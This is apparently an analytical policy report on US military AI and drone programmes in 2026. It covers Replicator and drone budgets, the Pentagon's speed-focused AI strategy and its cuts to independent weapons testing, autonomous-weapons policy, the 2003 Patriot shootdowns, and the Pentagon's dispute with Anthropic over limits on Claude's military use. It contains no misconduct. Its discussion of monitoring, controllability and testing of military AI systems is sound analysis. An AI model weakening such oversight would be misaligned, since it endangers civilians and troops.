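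Ukraine also has a great deal of combat video, and a country at peace cannot easily buy an equivalent. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Developers can also use such footage to train recognition software on the camouflage, damage and bad weather found at the front.

Most of these gains depend on updating the drones quickly. For example, a pilot complains that the drone loses track of moving trucks, engineers rewrite the software, and the unit tries the new version in combat. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, make, field and adapt drones quickly a core factor in battlefield success.

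Frontier AI research contributed little directly to these drones. The computer on an FPV drone runs a small image-recognition program, which is very different from the largest language models. Despite its lead in such models, America lagged far behind Ukraine in cheap drones, as Horowitz and Ding would expect. Frontier models might matter more if they become able to coordinate many drones.

Fielding software quickly is easier to defend for FPV drones than for most weapons. When rushed software fails, the army usually loses only a cheap aircraft, and the engineers hear about the fault within days. An army that gave up this trial and error to run longer tests could lose more than it gained. But published hit rates don't show how often a guided drone hits the wrong vehicle, so they don't measure the danger to civilians or friendly troops.

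### Replicator

The Pentagon announced its first big response, Replicator, on 28 August 2023. The initiative was to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Most were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and aircraft in the Pacific.

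DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that only hundreds of drones had arrived by Replicator's deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme until that summer, said thousands more were under contract and still in production. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact number was classified. Two months before the deadline, Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft.

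People familiar with the programme said it was moving too slowly and that the armed forces had struggled to work out how to use some of the systems. Software was also a problem. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* counted seven companies that the Pentagon had hired for navigation and for coordinating drones in swarms. The programme's secrecy made it harder for outsiders to spot these problems early. Some members of Congress complained that they could not find out what the programme was buying or how commanders planned to use the purchases.

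Comparing the Pentagon's drone output with Ukraine's millions is a little unfair, because Ukraine mostly builds short-range FPV drones. American drones for the Pacific must fly or sail much farther, since the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so they cost more and take longer to make. But officials knew the distances when they promised thousands of drones in two years.

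### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under the command that runs American special forces. The Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme.

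Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill in the Senate without votes from the other side. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides that sum as follows:

| Purpose | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 |
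| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying drone forces while under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| People, exercises and training | 4.3 |

The first item would buy about 480,000 attack drones at $35,000 each, the price of an Iranian Shahed. The real number would be much lower because the item also covers boats and submarines, which cost far more. Even so, the military would probably run short of factories and trained operators before it ran out of money.

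Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said putting the money in a separate bill would allow more freedom over when to spend it and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* called the choice a gamble, because Republicans could lose a chamber of Congress in the elections that November.

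The gamble has gone badly so far. By early September the House and two committees had backed the $1 billion in the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), but there was still no bill for the $53.6 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to limit the Group's spending until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required. Senate appropriators, who write the spending bills, had doubted since June that another reconciliation bill would pass, according to Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion defence package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as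 Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

That month the Senate Appropriations Committee offered a smaller but steadier sum. Its *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the Group's work, spread across the armed services, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. If the $3 billion comes on top of the original $1 billion, the Group would get about 7% of its request, which is still nearly 18 times its 2026 budget.

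The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that lasting progress needs predictable yearly funding increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". This is a good argument, because a manufacturer has little reason to build a factory for a single year of orders.

### Why money is slow to become capability

Funding for software is a less visible problem. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commanders buy most of their AI software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and fuel. The Pentagon has a separate account for software, but it is still a limited pilot. When a war makes fuel and repairs more urgent, less money is left for software.

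By May 2026 the war with Iran had cost at least $29 billion, and the Navy was cutting exercises and flying hours. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defence. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions but no dedicated money for the AI software that President Trump had ordered agencies to adopt that month. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", which the request did not explain in detail.

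Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the armed forces, and Lackey acknowledges a commercial interest in the funding. But the committee's plan for steadier funding rests on reasoning similar to Lackey's. The Pentagon's biggest AI request, $46 billion for computing infrastructure, was in the same doubtful reconciliation package as the drones, so the department could end up with neither the computers nor a secure source of money for the software.

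Purchasing rules also slow the American effort. Officials start preparing a Pentagon budget roughly two years before they can spend it, and drone designs in Ukraine can be replaced several times in that period. The Group's entire $54.6 billion request was for research and development money, which lets officials buy a few items, test them and change their minds. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's spending plans, told reporters that the department does not typically use such money to buy large quantities of a single item. That makes it an awkward way to supply a force that needs hundreds of thousands of drones.

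If each drone needs its own pilot, thousands of drones need thousands of pilots, along with mechanics, radio frequencies and launch sites. Swarm software is meant to let one person direct many drones. It has to divide up targets, prevent collisions, connect products from rival companies and keep working when jamming cuts the drones off from each other. Nobody had fielded a fully autonomous swarm in Ukraine when Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026, so Ukraine had no finished version to share.

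The Pentagon set aside $4.5 billion for software to control drone swarms, 8% of the drone money in the reconciliation request, and planned to develop and test it at the same time. Rushing this software is more dangerous than rushing a $50 guidance module, because an error in shared control software could send the whole swarm to the wrong place, while a pilot's mistake usually affects one drone.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

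On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is that armed forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. The command would both buy and operate equipment, so that soldiers and engineers could change designs together. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to set it up.

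Hegseth's reading of Ukraine is sound and improves on Replicator, which mainly set a target number and a deadline. He also announced career paths for drone specialists, which the armed forces will need to keep people long enough for them to become skilled. In Horowitz's account of military innovation, reorganising in this way is often harder than finding the money.

An internal memo of 30 November set out the next steps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported these dates:

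- 4 December 2026: tell the services how to set up careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: discuss the command's legal powers with Congress
- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

A new command of this kind needs a law, though the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Initial capability normally means that an organisation can begin its work. The term doesn't specify how many drones will be ready, so the Pentagon could meet this deadline more easily than Replicator's and still have few drones. The command is due to open on the first day of fiscal 2028, so other offices will have to decide how to use the 2027 money.

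### Do smaller wars speed up great-power arms races?

Kempkey and colleagues think it is almost certain that wars such as Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons and parts. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones, and Iran has applied what it learned from their use in Ukraine to weapons for the Houthis and Hezbollah.

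The paper leaves open whether this makes a war between great powers more likely. War could become more likely if leaders decide that AI favours the attacker, or if faster weapons leave them too little time to think in a crisis. Arms build-ups have been most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. But drones in Ukraine seem so far to favour the defender. The paper also gives weight to Scharre's objection that AI competition is not really an arms race, and it accepts that much of the spending might have happened without any war to learn from.

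The paper suggests, more tentatively, that smaller wars may push armies to field AI they cannot reliably control, if making it safer reduces speed or performance. But soldiers also want weapons that do what they expect, so these wars could instead push armies toward more reliable AI. The paper does not quantify this risk.

The American response supports the first half of the argument. The Pentagon says in its budget document that its drone plan builds on lessons from recent conflicts, and Hegseth justified the new command by pointing to Ukraine. But Replicator was a response to China's build-up from the start, and the Pentagon might well have wanted cheap drones without the war. These programmes also show only one great power reacting. To call this a race, we would need evidence that China is building more because of them.

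The full 2027 request would have raised the Pentagon's budget by 44% in a year, far above the 10% that marks an arms race under the spending test Scharre borrowed from Wallace. The Senate bill, at nearly $1.1 trillion, is below that threshold, at most about 9% above the previous year's $1.01 trillion before adjusting for inflation. Drones account for only a small part of either increase.

Chinese planners also have to decide which figure to believe. The $14.4 billion for defence against drones should not worry them much, but the rest could help the United States fight over Taiwan. If they prepare for a $54.6 billion drone force and Congress pays for a $4 billion one, the United States will have provoked a build-up without getting the weapons to match it, much as the Soviet Union did when Khrushchev boasted about its missiles.

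## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the cuts to weapons testing

The push for drones is part of a wider policy of moving faster. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that independently checks whether American weapons work, and in January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that lists testing as an obstacle. Opponents of racing predict this kind of behaviour, so the two decisions are the most direct evidence on whether competition between countries reduces safety work. The evidence is not clear-cut, because the cuts came before the strategy and Hegseth gave other reasons for them.

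### What the January strategy orders

The Department of War's strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and names seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the way.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies work out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
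| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours, not years |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading commercial models to all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month. The leaders had six months, until 9 July 2026, to get future users to demonstrate the first results. Every service, command and agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI across the Pentagon, ranks all these projects "by speed and impact".

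Four of the instructions matter most for safety:

- Troops must get new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon must make this a main criterion when it buys models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law.
- Officials must approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

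The sentence about blockers puts testing among the policies that get in the way, because its list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording is clumsy, and a generous reader could take it to mean that officials should clear away whatever slows testing down. Hegseth also ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which covers what the Pentagon may do with a model but not how well the model works.

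What the Pentagon measures may affect safety more than any of these instructions. Hegseth told CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy, how long each cycle of improvement takes, how much people use the systems, what the systems contribute to missions and how "objective" the models are. The public text does not require a count of errors or accidents, though the classified annexes may. Funding will depend largely on usage and contribution to missions. A project leader who stops for two months to fix a serious fault will therefore look slower in the next two monthly reports than one who has not checked for faults.

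Thirty days is also very little time for security checks, connection to military networks and any testing of the model itself. Chinese models are only a few months behind, so two more months of testing would use up a good part of the American lead. That could matter in hacking but hardly at all in supply or intelligence analysis, yet the same deadline applies to every use.

### The June memorandum

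On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that asks for speed and safety together. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the same order that called for a reserve of AI experts, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and to make frontier models widely available "without delay". It also requires every AI system they adopt to have four properties:

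- *reliability*: it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions
- *robustness*: it keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones its makers did not intend
- *steerability*: people can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives
- *controllability*: people can monitor what it does and correct it

Testers could use the definitions of reliability and robustness to set passing scores. Setting one for steerability is harder, because researchers have no agreed way to check what objectives a large model has learned.

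The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. It directed agencies to prioritize research on all four properties and called for plans that include a test range for AI. Both the research and the range depend on money from Congress.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that Trump put no office in charge of assurance and directed no funding to it. They are right about the funding but overstate the lack of responsibility a little, since the Pentagon must submit its test methods through the director of the National Security Agency. They also wrongly attribute the 30-day rule to the memorandum, when it comes from Hegseth's strategy. Trump set no such limit, so the Pentagon could lengthen its own deadline for the riskier uses without disobeying him.

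### Which deadlines the Pentagon met

The Pentagon has a poor record of meeting deadlines that outsiders can check. Congress set one of these deadlines for a report on the cuts to the testing office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

| Due | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the 2026 spending law | Report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing | Not submitted by May 2026 |
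| 9 July 2026 | First demonstrations of the seven projects | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Apparently no published update by early December |
| 3 October 2026 | Send standard test methods to the White House | Not known |

The claim about the demonstrations rests on one article from August. According to that article, the department had made no statement about the projects' status. The demonstrations may have taken place later or in secret. Outsiders cannot judge the test methods because the White House reviews them before publication, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

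If the July demonstrations were late, testing rules were probably not the main cause, since the Barrier Removal Board could waive most of them. Kane and Chaudhry think that clearing away old rules was necessary and overdue, but that the Pentagon now lacks the people, infrastructure and policies to spread AI beyond a few keen offices. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its capacity to evaluate models accordingly.

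### Directive 3000.09

The directive that the Pentagon was supposed to update is its main policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original in 2012, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) explains the first major revision, from January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation, had the job of revising the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

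The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the main requirements:

- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war, its safety rules and the rules of engagement.
- The weapon must have shown under realistic conditions that it is reliable and effective.
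- Any AI in it must comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI.

Lawfare explains that the directive bans no weapons, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it bans certain ones. It sets out which weapons are autonomous enough to need an additional formal review before anyone develops them.

Much depends on the definition of "autonomous". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a guided drone in Ukraine, can attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether an operator selected those targets.

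"Appropriate levels" of judgment is vague too, by design. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is true, but it makes the rule hard to break. How the directive applies to AI agents that propose and carry out plans is also unclear, since its definitions are about weapons. A planner can use AI to choose hundreds of targets and then hit them with missiles that aren't autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

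Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not seem to have published one since, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Missing the deadline may have been the safer outcome. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He wrote that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's soldiers or civilians to get the ally to close its bases to American forces.

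The directive is also a policy, not a law, and on a plain reading of the strategy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive it. Congress could prevent that. NOTUS reports that the annual defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. A Senate panel had approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

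### The cuts to the testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over failed weapons, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run most of their own tests. The office checks that the tests are realistic, judges the results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, so a general who wants a weapon cannot simply overrule it.

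Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It gave the office seven days to notify everyone who would lose a post and ended its contractors' support within the same week. The office then had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

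GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that came out on 30 June, describes the effects. The office's "action officers", who each follow particular weapons, said that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, or both. For about two months they could not get at test data, because a contractor had managed it. They also lost secure rooms in which to work on classified weapons. The appendix breaks down the civilian posts:

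| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89, not 126. The other 37 posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of these directorates dealt with emerging technologies, so it was probably among the parts of the office most concerned with AI.

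The office also monitors fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Some of the 92 had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that some no longer needed monitoring, and nobody has shown how far the lack of staff influenced those decisions. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly six just afterwards, then fell to almost four after the partial recovery.

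Fast-track programmes are the biggest gap. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services prototype and field weapons quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 of these programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Action officers told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes.

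GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had. Most of the programmes on the list are conventional ships, aircraft and missiles, so the cuts are more relevant to testing in general than to AI. However, it has become harder for outsiders to find a weapon fielded with such faults. In August, members of both armed services committees complained in a letter that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

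### The responsible-AI office

CDAO and the individual services are responsible for most of the chatbots and decision-support systems on which the strategy concentrates. The Pentagon calls its effort to make such systems safe and trustworthy "responsible AI". In October 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts that month, or one person for every 126 uses. The services do most of the checking themselves, but these three people are supposed to help them.

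Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the GAO report, gives other findings:

- The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter.
- Four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with.
- By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.
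- CDAO was unlikely to fill the empty posts during its own reorganisation.

GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one use of AI each. Nine had at least begun to set up a body to oversee AI, but controls on individual systems were less consistent. Four organisations said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. Ten examples cannot represent all 378, but it is worrying that some organisations do not know whether their own systems will be monitored.

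CDAO has also lost some independence. It reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the research and engineering chief, who also sets up the Barrier Removal Board and receives the monthly figures on speed. The same official is therefore responsible for removing obstacles to AI and for the office that might insist on keeping some of them.

### Did competition cause the cuts?

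In his order of May 2025, Hegseth criticized redundant functions and "bureaucratic overhead", promised savings of more than $300 million a year, and said the office was affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The order does not mention AI or China. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review behind the order. In 2025 the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts, a tenth of the total, according to Army Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026).

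The testing office lost 76% of its authorised posts, which a general campaign to shrink the government cannot fully explain. At the average rate of cuts, it would have kept about 113 posts. The saving is not a convincing reason by itself either, because it comes to about 0.03% of a trillion-dollar budget. Most of it would have to come from contractors and other spending, since the 96 lost posts would cost only $24 million a year even at a generous $250,000 each. In their letter, members of Congress ask who produced the estimate of the saving.

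That leaves speed, which the order does mention. Hegseth was more explicit in a November 2025 speech on buying weapons, quoted by Defense News: "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." Officials can want speed for reasons other than foreign competition, since Americans have complained for decades that the Pentagon buys weapons slowly and expensively. The January strategy then links speed to competition by describing military AI as a race and listing testing among the things that slow it.

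Dislike of bureaucracy and a wish for faster weapons probably led Hegseth to gut the testing office, and the AI race probably gave the Pentagon a reason not to reverse the cuts later. The dates rule out the race as the original cause. The race explains even less about the responsible-AI council, which stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

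Some of what followed also goes against the prediction. The testing office recovered from 30 posts to 45 while talk of a race was increasing. Trump's memorandum ordered new test methods, and the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations on responsible AI, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. A list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, with the reasons for each, would be much better evidence than any of this. If it showed that officials had waived a safety test because China was about to field something similar, that would be the clearest evidence for the argument against racing.

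### The case for testing less before fielding

Defenders of the policy can argue that the old tests were made for another kind of machine. A missile stays much the same for years, so the Pentagon can test it thoroughly once and then buy thousands. A language model does many different tasks, and its maker may replace it within months. If the maker replaces it after four months, a six-month test would be useless. Kane and Chaudhry, who worry about the strategy, agree that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works.

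GAO, the government's own auditor, also wants change. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons tests, including bringing testers in earlier, testing in short, repeated rounds, using digital copies of weapons and asking users for their opinions throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

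But this is an argument for different testing, and probably more testing. If each of the eight companies on the secret networks releases four models a year, the Pentagon has to check a new one about every eleven days. That requires a permanent staff who know the systems and can rerun the same tests on each one.

Delaying a useful system can also kill people. Hegseth made this point in the November speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In Iraq, for example, soldiers drove unarmoured vehicles while the Pentagon hesitated. Suppose a system would save *b* lives a month, and a test would take *t* months and reduce by *q* the chance of an accident that would kill *f* people. The test saves lives on balance if *qf* is greater than *bt*. For an accident as bad as the Osprey crash, which killed 19, a three-month test that cuts the chance from 20% to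 5% prevents 2.85 deaths on average. The test is worth doing if the system would save less than about one life a month.

Very few systems would pass that mark in peacetime, though many would in wartime. Weighing risks "as if we were at war" means using the wartime value of *b* all the time, which makes nearly every test look too slow. In fairness to Hegseth, the United States was at war with Iran seven weeks after he signed the strategy, and nobody can make up missed months of preparation once a war starts.

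The strategy also relies on users to find faults. Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years", which is roughly how Ukrainian units improve their drones. This works well for faults that are common, easy to see and do little damage, but rare faults take many more uses to find. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each use, the chance that *n* uses will reveal it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, 100 trials have a 10% chance of finding it, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Ordinary tests can't run that long either, so soldiers often find such faults first. They lose a drone if the fault is in a $50 guidance module, but may lose an aircraft and its crew if it is in an air-defence missile.

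### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and can fire with little or no human action. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. A British board of inquiry published its findings the next year:

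1. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might use.
2. The battery sent out the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed.
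3. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to recognise threats, but not false alarms, and they fired.

Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired and hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

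On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the Army had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything fired. Then the unit's screens showed a ballistic missile, which did not exist, heading for its headquarters, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The precaution failed because the people who relied on it did not fully understand how the standby setting and the automatic mode worked together.

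A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the electronic identification worked badly, that batteries had too little access to what other units detected, and that the system was too automated for skies with many friendly aircraft. Crews had learned to trust the software, a case of automation bias. The panel also reported that the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and apparently destroyed most or all of them, so waiting to deploy Patriot until it was perfect might have led to more than three deaths.

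Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. A test with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 0.5% chance of producing such an accident, and testers would have needed about 60,000 flights to be 95% sure of seeing one. But testers could have found the weak parts that made the accident possible without reproducing the whole accident, so these odds are weaker support than they seem for the view that only field use reveals such faults. The panel noted that exercises had repeatedly exposed the poor identification equipment, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

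No one had rushed Patriot into service to beat a rival, and its faults remained after about two decades of use. Soldiers will have much less time to find the faults in commercial AI models. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, much of what users have learned about the old one's rare mistakes no longer applies, and someone has to start looking again.

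## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, the language model in Maven, because of a contract dispute, not the model's mistakes. Anthropic, Claude's maker, had refused to drop two limits on military use of the model. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a term its own instructions had once linked to foreign spies and terrorists.

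### From negotiation to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon saw no danger in those terms at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

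That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" compulsory in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened either to name it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

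The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran, in which American forces used Claude, began the following day.

Negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

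### What each side argued

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. In the government's view, the law and elected leaders decide how the country uses force, and voters can replace a president but not the head of a technology company. The government also worried that a commander under missile attack could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit.

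Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that the armed forces cannot plan around an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

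Requiring that uses be "lawful" restricts the Pentagon less than the government suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any of them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Accepting "any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon decide whether a model is reliable enough, at a time when it has few people to test one. But outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's claims about reliability, since the court's order gives no error rates for Claude in these roles. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these claims, because a reputation for caution helps it sell its products.

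The two positions are easier to reconcile than the rhetoric implies, because the government can decide how to use force while a company decides what to sell. The Pentagon answered that ending its own purchases would not be enough, because it also received Claude inside other contractors' software. That concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the armed forces. The government later conceded that no law allowed that ban.

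### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 law on military supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | Blocked the ban on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
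| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Pentagon may still choose another supplier | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Because the second designation stayed in force, the Pentagon could maintain its ban after losing in California.

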